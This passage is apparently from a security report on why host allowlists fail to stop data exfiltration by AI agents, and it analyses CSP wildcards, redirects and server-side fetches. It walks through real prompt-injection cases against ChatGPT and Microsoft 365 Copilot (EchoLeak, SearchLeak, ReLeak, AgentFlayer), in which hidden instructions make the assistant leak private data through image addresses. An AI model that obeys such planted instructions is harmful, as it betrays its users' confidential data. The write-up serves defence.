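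The attacker can sign up after the developer has written the list, because a wildcard only matches text. Under W3C's CSP Level 2 standard, for instance, the browser compares the end of the requested host name with the part of the entry after the asterisk, without checking who owns the name or when they registered it. Even if every existing Azure customer were trustworthy, the entry would also match the host name of a customer who signed up the next day. An attacker can also choose a cloud service that the target's list allows, since a website sends its CSP to every visitor.

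An exact hostname avoids this problem as long as the right people control it. For Acme, acme.storage.example.com meets that condition if only Acme's staff can read the stored files and the request logs.

Rehberger found that ChatGPT's link filter accepted addresses under windows.net, which includes Azure's storage service. Each storage account has its own subdomain of blob.core.windows.net, and its owner can read a log of the requests it receives. Rehberger told OpenAI about this in October 2024, but *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* (Embrace The Red, 2025) reports that the method still worked. In the demonstration, ChatGPT read a document with hidden instructions and displayed an image from Rehberger's storage account, with recent chat history added to the image's address, so the history appeared in his log.

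*AgentFlayer*, by the security company Zenity, describes an attack that exploits the same weakness through a document that a user uploads for ChatGPT to summarise. Hidden instructions in the document made ChatGPT search the user's connected Google Drive for API keys and put them in an image address. ChatGPT's filter blocked the image when the address pointed to an ordinary testing service. It allowed the address of a real picture in Zenity's Azure storage, and Zenity could then read the keys in Azure's log. The filter seems to have judged the address largely by its host.

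In both demonstrations, ChatGPT only requested an image from the storage account, so a rule against uploads would not have helped. The account's owner received the data through the log.

OpenAI had not explained how the filter decided which addresses were safe, so outsiders could not tell whether it used a wildcard for windows.net or had the same effect some other way. Rehberger asked the company to publish its approved domains and let business customers change them. Embrace The Red later reported that OpenAI strengthened the filter enough to stop these attacks around August 2025. OpenAI now lets ChatGPT load an address automatically if the company's web crawler has already found that exact address in public. A picture's address might qualify, but adding a user's private key to it would almost certainly disqualify it.

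### Adding paths to a Content Security Policy

If one host serves many customers, the obvious repair is to list the path as well. CSP has allowed this since Level 2. An entry that ends in a slash approves everything in that directory, and an entry without the slash approves a single file. A site could approve its own form like this, along with a second host for its pictures:

```
img-src www.example.org forms.example.com/f/7Q2K/
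```

The browser now blocks an image address that leads directly to form 9XW4. This works for services that put the customer's identifier in the path, but it would not work for a service such as Google Analytics, which puts it in the query string.

Unfortunately, the browser stops checking the path after a redirect. A redirector is an address that answers by sending the visitor to another address. Suppose www.example.org has one at /go:

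| Image address | Result |
|---|---|
| forms.example.com/f/7Q2K/submit | Allowed |
| forms.example.com/f/9XW4/submit | Blocked |
| www.example.org/go, redirecting to forms.example.com/f/9XW4/submit | Allowed |

In the last row, the browser checks the first address against the whole policy. The address passes because the site approved everything on www.example.org. The browser then checks only the scheme, host and port of the second address. These match the entry for forms.example.com, so the request reaches the wrong form.

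The designers of CSP chose this behaviour to protect the privacy of people who visit hostile websites, which can write their own CSPs. Suppose a social network's /me address redirects each signed-in visitor to a personal page such as /anna. An attacker's page could approve only /me and /anna, then try to load /me as an image. Without this behaviour, the browser would allow the redirect for Anna and block it for anyone else. The attacker's page could detect the difference and try one name after another until it learned who was visiting.

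Mike West of Google argued for path rules in 2012 and added them to the Chrome browser. In *Remove paths from CSP?*, West (2014) wrote "I think I was wrong to do so" and proposed dropping them. He had known of the leak since the previous May, but newer work had shown that it was much more practical than he had thought.

His colleague Michal Zalewski doubted that removing paths would solve the problem. Many Google services redirect visitors to accounts.google.com depending on whether they have signed in, so a policy containing only host names could still reveal whether a visitor was signed in. West agreed, but thought revealing a username was much worse. Both men saw a use for paths in restricting scripts, since paths could keep a page from loading unsafe files from an approved host.

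The browser also could not hide the result of the check from the page, because a page can notice when an image is blocked, as a message on W3C's mailing list explained that day. West eventually proposed keeping paths but ignoring them after a redirect, so that the attacker's page would get the same result for Anna and Ben. The proposal was a variant of an idea from Egor Homakov, a security researcher who had written about the leak.

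W3C adopted the proposal. W3C admits in the Level 2 standard that the loss of precision "isn't wonderful" but calls the rule a reasonable compromise. The Level 3 draft of August 2026 keeps the rule.

The protection a path gives a site owner now depends on every other entry. Adding a host with a suitable redirector makes the entry for form 7Q2K useless, even though that entry hasn't changed. Weichselbaum and colleagues advise against relying on path rules because redirectors are common in complex web applications, for instance in sign-in systems. In their 2016 data, about 7% of the policies' script rules used a host with a path, while 70% used a host with a wildcard, which makes an entry broader than a single host.

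Path rules may still work on a small site that approves a few hosts with no redirectors. Craig Francis argued this on W3C's mailing list in July 2019, noting that a redirect is unlikely in a place that holds only static files. West, whose reply Oda quoted in the same discussion, did not object to some kind of path restriction in a future standard, but he thought the existing rules complicated the software that reads policies and were "more or less neutered" by the redirect exception. Anyone relying on a path rule today has to know that no approved host will redirect a request to an address the attacker chooses, and has to keep checking as those hosts change.

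### Checking paths in an egress proxy

An egress proxy can enforce path rules more strictly than a browser. Browsers ignore paths after a redirect because a hostile website could otherwise write a CSP and learn private information from what the browser blocks. A company writes the rules for its own proxy, so it has no reason to ignore paths. When a server responds with a redirect, the sandboxed program's second request also has to pass through the proxy, which can check the full new address.

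To read paths on an encrypted site, though, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which causes problems beyond the work of managing certificates. Some programs keep their own list of trusted certificates and need separate configuration. Others accept only the certificate they expect from the real server, so they stop working unless the operator exempts their traffic from decryption, and therefore from the path rules.

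Decryption also makes the proxy a more valuable target, because the proxy then handles passwords, keys and files in readable form instead of only relaying encrypted bytes. An attacker who breaks into it can read data from every sandbox it serves, so the operator has to protect the proxy and its logs accordingly.

The operator also has to write the path rules, which requires knowing how each service arranges its addresses. A rule for one form is easy because the form's identifier is in the path. For a code host, the operator might have to approve separate paths for downloading code, reporting bugs and uploading changes, each restricted to the company's repositories. Some services receive every request at the same path and read the destination from the request body, so path rules can't separate their customers. A company with a few approved services can probably manage this, but it would be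 harder with the 205 domains in the list from *Permission Denied*.

### The Public Suffix List

An administrator who wants to avoid dangerous wildcards needs to know which parent domains have unrelated customers under them. The Public Suffix List, a public file, records many of these. ICANN's *SSAC Advisory on the Use of Static TLD / Suffix Lists* defines a public suffix as a domain under which parties unaffiliated with its owner may register subdomains. Examples are org and co.uk. Browsers use the list to stop one website from setting a cookie, a small piece of stored data, for every site under co.uk.

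The Public Suffix List has a section for the internet's official domain endings and a private section for companies that give subdomains to customers. According to Mozilla's *Public Suffix List/Uses*, Amazon, Google, GitHub and Microsoft have entries in the private section. M3AAWG, an industry group that fights online abuse, describes several kinds of business that share domains this way, including cloud companies, content delivery networks and makers of home network devices.

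In November 2023 a Microsoft representative asked the list's maintainers to add several Azure domains so that browsers would keep its customers' cookies apart (edwa001, 2023, *Azure updates for Microsoft Corporate Domains*). A reviewer noticed that names under cloudapp.azure.com have a region after the customer's own label, so an entry without a wildcard would have treated all the customers in a region as one site. Microsoft changed the entry to `*.cloudapp.azure.com`.

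On 2 February 2024, the maintainers accepted the request, which also covered Azure's storage domain, blob.core.windows.net. That domain had been listed as shared in a public file for eight months when Rehberger reported the weakness in ChatGPT's filter that October.

A program could use the list to check wildcards before an administrator approves them. Let P be the set of public suffixes. A wildcard entry *.d is unsafe if

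d ∈ P, or some p ∈ P ends in .d.

The first part catches *.blob.core.windows.net. The second is needed for *.azure.com, because the shared domain is further down, under cloudapp.azure.com. *.acme.github.io would pass, because everything under that name belongs to one GitHub customer. Organisations that issue certificates for encrypted websites already make a similar check. According to Mozilla, they are supposed to check under industry rules whether a wildcard certificate would cover a public suffix and, if so, make sure the applicant owns the whole domain.

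A wildcard can be unsafe even when its domain isn't on the Public Suffix List. The list accepts private entries only from a domain's owner, and its maintainers generally turn down small projects, so a company can give subdomains to thousands of strangers without appearing on it. A program with an old copy of the list will also miss recent additions. The maintainers warn that an entry is no indication of security or trust.

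The list also can't help when customers share a host name. It records where one customer's domain ends and the next begins, but everyone's Google Forms are on docs.google.com and everyone's Apps Scripts are on script.google.com. Customers of Anthropic's API also share a host name, and only the credential separates one from another. An administrator could check all three host names against the list and receive no warning.

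## When an approved host passes data on

In the leaks described so far, the data stopped at an approved host and the attacker read it there, through an account, a form or a log. Some approved hosts pass data on to hosts that aren't on the list. The attacker then needs only a web server to receive it, not an account with the approved service.

An approved host can pass data on through a redirect or a server-side fetch. In a redirect, the client (the browser or program that made the first request) makes the second request itself. In a server-side fetch, the approved service makes the second request from its own servers. Software that checks every address the client contacts against the host list can stop a redirect, but not a server-side fetch.

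### Redirectors

Websites have ordinary reasons to run redirectors. They count clicks on the links in a newsletter, return people to the right page after they sign in, and turn long addresses into short ones. Suppose www.example.org counts clicks on its links to a news site. Each visit takes three steps:

```
1. Client -> www.example.org     GET /go?to=https://news.example.net/today
2. www.example.org -> client     302 Found
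                                 Location: https://news.example.net/today
3. Client -> news.example.net    GET /today
```

The reply in step 2 contains a status code and a new address, but usually no useful page content. Browsers request the new address automatically, so the visitor rarely notices.

If the redirector accepts any address, an attacker can name their own server and have the agent put private text in place of "today". In step 1 the text goes to www.example.org, which the company has approved. In step 2 it comes back to the client, and in step 3 the client sends it to the attacker. A short link with a fixed destination is less useful to the attacker, because the private text has to end up in the second address.

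Whether a host list stops the leak depends on where the check happens:

| Where the check happens | Hosts it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A link filter that reads the address once, before anyone requests it | www.example.org | Data leaves |
| A browser applying a Content Security Policy | Both | Browser blocks step 3 |
| An egress proxy | Both | Proxy refuses step 3 |

The browser and the proxy both check the host again after a redirect. A link filter finishes before step 1, so it cannot check the host again.

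In January 2026 OpenAI gave redirects as one of its reasons for not relying on lists of well-known sites. This is a good argument against checks that look only at the first domain, and OpenAI limits its claim to those. It is a weaker argument against a browser or proxy that checks the domain at every redirect.

An application could instead find out where a link redirects and verify the destination before showing the link to the user, as *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recommends. But the application can only learn where an address leads by requesting it, so if it follows the redirects all the way to the end, it delivers the private text to the attacker during the check. It has to read the new address in each reply and stop before contacting a host that isn't on the list.

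Even then, the redirector could send the application to a harmless page and, a minute later, send the user's browser to the attacker's server. The check is therefore most reliable in the client that makes the real request, or in a proxy that all of the client's traffic passes through.

### Server-side fetch

Many services fetch web addresses for their users. When someone posts a link in a chat application, the application's servers may fetch the page to show its title and a picture. Some email services load the pictures in messages through an image proxy, so that senders don't learn the reader's network address. A search engine that accepts a picture's address has to download the picture before it can find similar ones.

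Here is the same news page, this time with an imaginary preview service:

```
1. Client -> preview.example.org             GET /card?url=https://news.example.net/today
2. preview.example.org -> news.example.net   GET /today
3. news.example.net -> preview.example.org   The page
4. preview.example.org -> client             Its title and picture
```

The client makes only one request, in step 1. The browser or egress proxy checks it and finds preview.example.org on the list. The service then makes the request in step 2 from its own data centre, where the company's list doesn't apply. If an attacker chose the second address and the agent put private text in it, that text reaches the attacker in step 2. The attacker's server doesn't have to return a real page, because it has already logged the address.

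Checking every redirect doesn't stop this, because the client never receives a redirect. The reply in step 4 is an ordinary preview from an approved host. A proxy that decrypts traffic can read all of step 1, so it could look for a second address inside the query string and check that one too. But as with path rules, its operator would have to know how each approved service arranges its requests.

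The difference is easy to write down. When a client follows redirects, it makes a series of requests r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, and the software can require that

host(rᵢ) ∈ L for every i from 1 to n.

In a server-side fetch, the client sends request r₁ to a service, which then makes another request, s. The software can test only whether host(r₁) is in L, the list of approved hosts, but the data goes to host(s).

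Approving a host lets data reach that host and every host it will contact when a user asks it to. A service that fetches any public address can therefore pass data to any host on the public web. If the list includes even one such service, it no longer limits where data can go, at least for data short enough to fit in an address. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, the company would also have to confine the preview service, which it has no way to do.

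The two mechanisms can also combine. Suppose the preview service fetches pages only from its own list of 50 news sites, and one of those sites has a redirector that accepts any address. If the service checks only the first address before following the redirect, it can still deliver data to the attacker. To prevent this, the service would have to check each redirect itself, because its customers can't.

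Code sandboxes also have this problem. In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) reported in October that researchers at the security company AIR had found a way for data to leave Vercel Sandbox through an approved server that contacted an unapproved one. The name the filter had checked therefore did not show where the data ended up.

### EchoLeak and Microsoft Teams

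Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office applications. To answer a question, it searches the email, chats and files that the user can open and gives the relevant ones to its language model. Anyone can send the user an email, so the model's input can include an outsider's text alongside confidential documents.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built an attack that exploited this, named it EchoLeak, and reported it to Microsoft. An attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. The user doesn't need to open it. When the user later asks Copilot a question and Copilot retrieves the email, the instructions lead it to put private data into the address of an image in its answer. The browser then requests the image.

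Microsoft had several defences against this. According to Reddy and Gujral, the email got past a classifier meant to detect hidden instructions, and the image address got past a filter meant to remove outside links. The last defence was the Copilot page's Content Security Policy, which let the browser load images only from listed hosts. It blocked image addresses on the attacker's own server.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, printed the list when the Aim researchers published their work. It had 29 different entries, almost all for Microsoft's own services, and 11 of them were wildcards. The researchers searched the approved services for one that would pass the data on.

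They ruled out redirectors first. These would have failed because the policy would have blocked the attacker's host after the redirect. Ravia instead says that a browser expecting an image won't follow a redirect, but browsers normally do follow redirects for images.

SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared documents and internal websites, looked more promising because the entry *.sharepoint.com approved every customer's subdomain, including an attacker's. But SharePoint Online no longer lets customers add server-side code to their pages, so the Aim researchers could not record requests there as Rehberger had with Google's Apps Scripts.

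SharePoint has a function that fetches content from an outside address to embed it in a page. Microsoft's server makes the request, so the browser's policy doesn't apply to it. For the attack to work, however, the user first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site, and few people would accept one from a stranger.

A service in Microsoft Teams removed that obstacle. Teams fetches outside addresses to prepare previews, and it did this without an invitation. The user's browser asked an approved Teams host for an image, and the request contained an address on the attacker's server. The Teams service then requested that address, and the attacker's server logged this second request, including the private data. The user saw at most an image that failed to load.

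Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June under CVE-2025-32711, the flaw's number in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws. The company said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" attack of its kind, meaning that it worked against a product in commercial use.

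Their paper also rates possible defences, and judges that a strict Content Security Policy would close the gap. Such a policy has no wildcards and approves only the vendor's own hosts, and only those the product needs. The rating is theoretical, because they worked from public information and ran no experiments. Most of the advice is sound. Approving only the hosts the product needs would have stopped the leak through Teams, if Copilot could do without pictures from the Teams host. But approving only the vendor's own hosts would not have been enough, because Teams and SharePoint belong to Microsoft.

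Reddy and Gujral also suggest sending any permitted fetches through an internal proxy. The fetch would then run on a server the vendor controls, but it would still be a server-side fetch. Such a proxy confines data only if it applies its own rules to every address it contacts. If it fetches any address it receives, it is another service like the one in Teams.

### SearchLeak and Bing

The list that Ravia printed in 2025 also contained *.bing.com, which covers Microsoft's search engine. A year later, the security company Varonis used that entry to get data out of Copilot again. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes an attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's email, meetings and files.

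This attack required one click. The attacker sent the user a link to Copilot's search page, and the search text in the link contained instructions that Copilot followed. Copilot looked up an email and put its title into an image address. Microsoft's software converted such images into harmless text only once the answer was complete, after the browser had already requested the image.

The policy still prevented the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly. Bing has a function for searching by image, however, that accepts the address of a picture. The data went through these steps:

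1. The browser requested an image from Bing. The host was on the list, so the policy allowed the request.
2. Bing's servers tried to download the picture from the address inside the request, which was on the attacker's server.
3. The attacker's server logged the address, including the title of the user's email.

Companies often send security codes in the titles of emails, and an attacker who obtains a code before it expires may be able to sign in to the user's account with that company. Varonis says the same method could reach calendar entries and the content of emails and files, since Copilot can search everything the user has permission to open.

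SearchLeak got past two checks that depended on host names, even though both identified the host correctly. The link that started the attack led to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that look for suspicious links were unlikely to block it. The image request then passed the browser's policy because it went to Bing.

According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Microsoft assigned the flaw the number CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and rated it critical. Microsoft has since fixed it.

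Varonis classes the Bing step as server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests its operator didn't intend. The name fits only partly, because search by image requires Bing to download the picture a user names, and Bing did just that. The unintended part was that the address contained someone's email.

The usual defences against server-side request forgery are mainly meant to stop an outsider from using a public server to reach private machines behind it, such as an internal database. Security teams therefore block requests to private network addresses, and Reddy and Gujral recommend this for proxies too. But the attackers' servers in EchoLeak and SearchLeak were on the public internet, so a service could block every private address and still pass the data on to them.

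### ReLeak and background processing

On 3 December 2026, the team of Aim researchers, now part of the network security company Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Copilot. In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Like EchoLeak, they start with an email that the user doesn't need to open. In two of them, Microsoft's own services carry the data out.

One of these again went through Bing. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains that Copilot put confidential information into an image address, and that Bing fetched the image when the user's browser loaded it. Cato reported its findings to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, after Varonis had announced that Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak, so that fix had evidently left at least one route through Bing open. Microsoft closed that route on 15 November.

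The other attack used Copilot's ability to save its work as a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document. The hidden instructions led it to save a document with a link whose address contained confidential data. When Microsoft's background processing later opened the file, the data left the company. Microsoft fixed this on 11 November, and Cato knows of no customers affected by any of the attacks.

The file attack is harder for a host list to stop than the image attacks. In the image attacks, the browser sends Bing a request that contains the attacker's address, so a more thorough check in the browser could find that address. The file attack doesn't need any such request from the user's browser. Copilot saves a document to the user's own storage, as people expect it to, and a different system makes the outside request later. A check would have to examine the links in the document or restrict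 the system that processes it.

### Finding and restricting services that fetch

Varonis advises companies to review their policies for hosts that fetch user-supplied addresses, and to treat each as a possible way out for data. An administrator can first check the service's documentation for functions that accept a web address. To test one, the administrator can give it the address of a page on a server the company runs, then check that server's log for a visit from the service.

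Such a review is manageable for a host with a single purpose, such as storing icons. It is much harder for *.bing.com or *.teams.microsoft.com, which cover every function on every subdomain. The researchers found the fetching function in Teams only after digging through several services. A review that finds no such function can also become outdated, because the operator may add a preview function next month.

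The operator of a service can help by putting functions that contact outside servers on a separate host. If a search engine kept its stored pictures on pictures.example.com and its search by image on lookup.example.com, a chat product could approve only the first. The product could still display pictures, and the browser would block requests to lookup.example.com. This works only while the picture host does not contact outside servers itself and the administrator does not approve *.example.com.

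Some products need to show pictures from all over the web and can't avoid fetching. For these, Reddy and Gujral suggest a signed media proxy, which fetches an address only if it comes with a valid signature and hasn't expired. The application holds a secret key k and computes

signature = MAC(k, address, expiry time),

where MAC is a function whose output nobody can feasibly produce without the key. The proxy computes the same value and refuses the request if the two differ. If an agent adds private text to a signed address, the signature no longer matches.

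The protection depends on which addresses the application signs. If it signs every image address in the model's answer, it will also sign the attacker's, and the proxy will fetch it. The application has to take the addresses from a source the hidden instructions can't influence, such as a fixed catalogue of pictures. The signature also protects only that one proxy. If *.bing.com stays on the list, the agent can still write an address that uses Bing's search by image, which requires no such signature.

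## What large studies of Content Security Policy measured

The individual leaks that researchers found in Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot prove that an approved host can carry data to an attacker, but they don't show how common unsafe hosts are. Measuring that requires testing thousands of lists. Outsiders can rarely see the lists that companies write for their agents, but they can see Content Security Policies, because a website sends its policy to every visitor.

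In 2016, Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google tested policies from across the web. They studied cross-site scripting rather than exfiltration, and called a policy bypassable if an attacker who could insert HTML into a page could also run a script there. By this standard, an approved host is unsafe if an attacker can use something on it to run code of their choosing.

### Testing 26,011 policies automatically

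The researchers used one of Google's search indexes, which held about 106 billion pages from a billion host names. Google's crawler had visited all of these pages within about 20 days. Some 3.9 billion pages, or 3.7%, had a Content Security Policy.

The researchers counted identical policies only once, because counting every page would have given a few large sites most of the weight. Small shops on the Chinese marketplace Alibaba, for instance, used the same policy on more than 600,000 host names. After replacing random values with placeholders and putting each policy's contents in a standard order, the researchers had 26,011 distinct policies.

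They then checked each policy for four faults:

- It allows scripts written directly into the page, using the keyword 'unsafe-inline', without a further safeguard.
- It sets no limit on plugins such as Flash, which could also run scripts.
- It approves scripts from any host, for example by listing all of https:.
- It lists a host with an unsafe endpoint, meaning an address on that host that an attacker can use to run a script.

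A program can find the first three faults from the policy alone. Finding unsafe endpoints also requires information about what the approved hosts offer. The researchers searched the index for two kinds of unsafe endpoint.

One kind was a data service that copies part of the request into a script. The program collected URLs with a parameter called callback, cb, json or jsonp. It changed the parameter's value, requested the URL again and checked whether the response began with the new value. This test found such services on 194,908 domains.

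The other kind was a copy of AngularJS, a popular library for building web pages. The program recognised it by a distinctive piece of its source code and found it on 101,330 domains.

### Why a harmless data service is unsafe to approve

A browser lets a page load scripts from other sites but normally stops it from reading their data. For years, web developers got around this with JSONP, a type of service that sends its data as a script. The page names one of its own functions in the request, and the service wraps the data in a call to that function. On an imaginary weather service, this might look as follows:

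```
Request:  https://api.example.com/weather?callback=showWeather
Answer:   showWeather({"city": "Oslo", "temperature": 4})
```

The browser runs the returned script, which passes the temperature to the page's showWeather function. The service copied the name showWeather into the script from the caller's request. If the service copies whatever the caller writes, an attacker can supply code instead of a name. Any page whose policy lists api.example.com will then run that code, because it comes from an approved host.

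The weather service's owner has little reason to change this. The attack harms another website, not the service or its visitors, and that website may have listed the host without telling the owner. Removing the function would break the pages of every customer who uses it. Weichselbaum and colleagues add that the owners of such services might not know about CSP.

AngularJS causes a similar problem. The library reads instructions from a page's HTML and carries them out. An attacker can load it from an approved host and insert instructions that the browser treats as ordinary text rather than as a script. This works even if the attacked site doesn't use AngularJS, as long as there is a copy anywhere on an approved host.

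Popular hosts were especially likely to have such endpoints. Of the 15 hosts that site owners approved most often for scripts, 12 allowed a bypass outright. Two more, both entries for Google Analytics, allowed one only if the policy also contained 'unsafe-eval', a setting that lets scripts turn text into code. About 82% of the policies with script rules contained that setting. The researchers found no bypass for the remaining host, connect.facebook.net. Nine of the 15 entries belonged to Google, the researchers' employer.

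### Four percentages that are easy to confuse

The study reports results for all distinct policies and for two smaller groups. One contains the policies that browsers enforced and that were meant to control scripts. The other contains the strict policies, which allowed neither inline scripts nor scripts from arbitrary hosts.

| Group | Policies | Bypassable for any reason | At least one unsafe host on the list |
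|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 94.72% | 75.81% |
| Enforced policies that control scripts | 22,425 | 94.68% | 79.17% |
| Strict policies | 2,437 | 51.05% | 41.65% |

The often-cited figure of nearly 95% is a poor measure of host lists because about 84% of all policies allowed inline scripts, which let an attacker write a script straight into the page without using an approved host. The 75.81% figure counts policies with at least one unsafe host, whatever other faults they had, so these policies would have remained bypassable even if their owners had fixed everything else.

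The strict policies are the fairest test because their owners had avoided the obvious mistakes. The researchers could still bypass 1,244 of them. In 1,015 of those, or about four in ten of all strict policies, the list included an unsafe host that defeated the policy. The other 229 could be bypassed only because they left plugins unrestricted, which matters much less now that browsers no longer run Flash.

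The paper also reports that 99.34% of hosts with a CSP got no protection against cross-site scripting from it. This figure counts hosts instead of distinct policies, so a weak policy that 600,000 shops share counts 600,000 times.

### What the length of a list implies

Half of the policies listed 12 hosts or more, and the longest listed 512. Weichselbaum and colleagues found that very short lists were "still quite safe" but longer ones were much less so. They could bypass 94.8% of policies with 12 hosts.

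A simple model shows how quickly the risk can build up. Suppose each host is unsafe with probability p, independently of the others. A list of n hosts is safe only if all of them are, so

chance of at least one unsafe host = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 0.948 for n = 12 gives

p = 1 − 0.052^(1/12) ≈ 0.22.

An unsafe-host rate of about 22% would therefore be enough to produce the result. The same rate gives these chances for other lengths:

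| Hosts on the list | Chance of at least one unsafe host |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 6 | 77% |
| 12 | 95% |
| 24 | 99.7% |

By the same formula, each host on a list of 12 could have at most a 0.43% chance of being unsafe if the whole list is to be safe 95% of the time. A reviewer who wrongly approved one host in a hundred would not meet that standard.

Real hosts don't fail independently, however, because site owners often choose the same ones. About 34% of all policies listed www.google-analytics.com, and 28% listed *.googleapis.com. Ten popular entries were enough to bypass 68% of all distinct policies. The 22% is therefore an average over popular hosts that nearly always fail and obscure ones that may rarely fail. Listing www.google.com alone is enough to make a policy bypassable, while a list of 12 small, single-purpose hosts could be much safer than it appears in the table.

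The researchers found that even if the top ten entries had no JSONP or AngularJS endpoints, an attacker could still have bypassed 66% of policies through other hosts. Most policies that contained one popular unsafe host evidently contained another.

The paper does not make clear whether the 94.8% counts only unsafe hosts or also faults such as inline scripts, in which case 22% would be too high. Its other figures favour the first reading. If at least 94.8% of lists with 12 or more hosts included an unsafe one, then a little over half of the shorter half must have too, since 75.81% of all policies had an unsafe host. That fits the remark that short lists are quite safe. If the 94.8% covered every fault, about nine in ten of the shorter half would have been bypassable, which does not fit that remark.

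### How well the figures have held up

Roth, Backes and Stock (2020) point out in *Assessing the Impact of Script Gadgets on CSP at Scale* that the study overcounted by treating a host as unsafe if it had any version of AngularJS. They instead tested whether the attack worked.

Their program visited the 10,000 most popular websites in 2019 and found 248 with a sound policy, by a definition similar to the 2016 one for strict policies. On 29 of these sites, the policy approved a host that seemed to have AngularJS. The program then simulated a flaw on each site that let an attacker insert HTML, and tried to run a harmless script. It succeeded on 24 sites, about 10% of the 248. On the other five, the file was only an add-on for AngularJS. In a wider test of 2,349 files that looked like AngularJS, 1,399 (60%) worked in the attack.

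The objection is correct, but it hardly changes the 2016 results, because nearly every policy with an AngularJS problem also had a JSONP problem. Leaving out AngularJS lowers the share of strict policies with an unsafe host from 41.65% to 39.7%. For the larger group of enforced policies, the share falls from 79.17% to 77.5%.

Roth and colleagues' figure of 10% can't replace the 41.65%, either, since they did not test JSONP services.

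Only 39% of the JSONP services returned whatever code the attacker supplied. The others restricted the characters, so an attacker could only call functions that already existed on the page. Weichselbaum and colleagues counted both kinds as bypasses, citing earlier work showing that calling existing functions can do as much damage. If the restricted services weren't counted, the share of unsafe policies would be lower, but the paper doesn't give the numbers needed to work out by how much.

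The study undercounted in another respect, because its program looked for only two kinds of endpoint. The paper describes others, including error messages that repeat part of the request and files that users upload. These are hard to find automatically, so the researchers regard their numbers as a minimum.

Roth and colleagues also tested what would happen if every popular site adopted a sensible policy. Their program recorded which scripts each site loaded and wrote a matching policy. The policy approved the exact address if a host supplied one script and the whole host if it supplied several. An attacker could have bypassed 3,441 of the resulting 8,330 policies using AngularJS. For 1,654 of those sites, the attack depended on a redirector, which works because browsers ignore paths after a redirect. These site owners would have made no mistake, since they would only have approved the scripts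 their sites already used.

Two of the real sites, Snapchat and Spotify, show how this happens. Snapchat approved scripts from its own site and four Google hosts, and Spotify had a longer list. Both lists included www.gstatic.com, from which many sites load the code for reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots. The same host also had a copy of AngularJS. Roth and colleagues suggested that Google put the two on separate hosts, so that a site could approve one without the other. Google's own researchers had publicly described the problem three years before this crawl, which suggests that an owner may leave an endpoint in place even after learning of the problem.

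### From running scripts to sending data

These studies measured whether an attacker could bring code in through an approved host. For an AI agent, the main question is whether data can leave through one. Nobody should therefore conclude that 95% of agents' host lists leak, or even 42%. The same host can pass one test and fail the other:

| Host | Can an attacker use it to run a script? | Can an outsider read data sent to it? |
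|---|---|---|
| www.google-analytics.com | Only if the policy allows 'unsafe-eval' | Yes, in the outsider's own account |
| connect.facebook.net | The 2016 study found no way | The study did not test this |
| The imaginary weather service | Yes | No, if only its owner sees the logs |

The 2016 study's criteria would make Google Analytics seem safer against exfiltration than it is, and the weather service less safe. A comparable study for agents would instead have to test whether an outsider can open an account on each host, receive a form's answers there, or make the host fetch an address.

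The problem has the same structure in both cases, though. One unsafe host defeats the whole list, and popular hosts are worse because they offer more functions and serve more people. The formula for list length also applies, but p would have to be the share of hosts through which data can reach an outsider, which the 2016 study does not give.

Criminals have combined the two weaknesses. Sansec's *Skimming Google defeats CSP* describes one of several 2020 skimming campaigns that sent stolen data to Google Analytics. In this one, the attackers also loaded their code from firebasestorage.googleapis.com, a Google storage service open to customers. A policy that approved *.googleapis.com for scripts and Google Analytics for connections would have allowed both steps. Sansec found this code on several dozen shops.

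### What browsers let out under a strict policy

Van Acker and colleagues studied exfiltration under CSP in 2016. They crawled pages from the 10,000 most popular domains and found 31,364 with a policy. Only 1,322 of these policies, about 4%, blocked ordinary requests to a host the attacker controlled. The rest did not effectively limit where data could go. Even 4% overstates how many policies confined data, because the count ignores data that leaves through an approved host.

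The researchers then tested whether the strictest policies would stop data from leaving. They set up pages that allowed only the site's own scripts, opened them in 12 desktop and mobile browsers, and watched their own servers for incoming data. All 12 browsers let data out under at least some conditions. Three of them did not support CSP, so only the results from the other nine are meaningful.

The data escaped because browsers prepare for pages that a visitor may open next. Before contacting a host, a browser has to look up its network address in the domain name system (DNS). To save time, many browsers look up the names in a page's links before anyone clicks. Each lookup eventually reaches a name server chosen by the domain's owner, so an attacker who puts data into a name under their own domain receives the data even though the browser never connects to the host. CSP did not cover these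 lookups. Some browsers also downloaded whole pages in advance without applying the policy.

A script could also navigate the browser window to the attacker's site with the data in the URL, and CSP had no rule for this either. In a September 2016 discussion of such leaks on a W3C mailing list, Anne van Kesteren, who worked on web standards, wrote that CSP should cover early DNS lookups and that he didn't understand why it didn't already.

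These gaps were in how browsers applied the list, not in the hosts on it. Browsers have changed a great deal since 2016, so the results can't show which of them still leak. The DNS route is still worth checking in an agent's sandbox, because programs that can look up any name can send data out in small pieces without making a web request. An operator can close this route by giving the sandbox no DNS access and having the egress proxy look up a name only after finding it on the host list.

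### Nonces: trusting the script instead of the host

Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that site owners could not realistically maintain a safe host list for a complex application. They recommended nonces, which were already part of CSP. A nonce is a random value that a server generates for a single use. Each time the server sends a page, it puts a new nonce in the policy and attaches the same value to every script that belongs there:

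```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'nonce-k7Rw2x'

<script nonce="k7Rw2x" src="https://api.example.com/menu.js"></script>
```

The browser runs only scripts that carry the right value. An attacker who inserts a script into the page can't guess the value, so the browser blocks the script even if it comes from api.example.com. It no longer matters whether that host also has a JSONP service or a copy of AngularJS.

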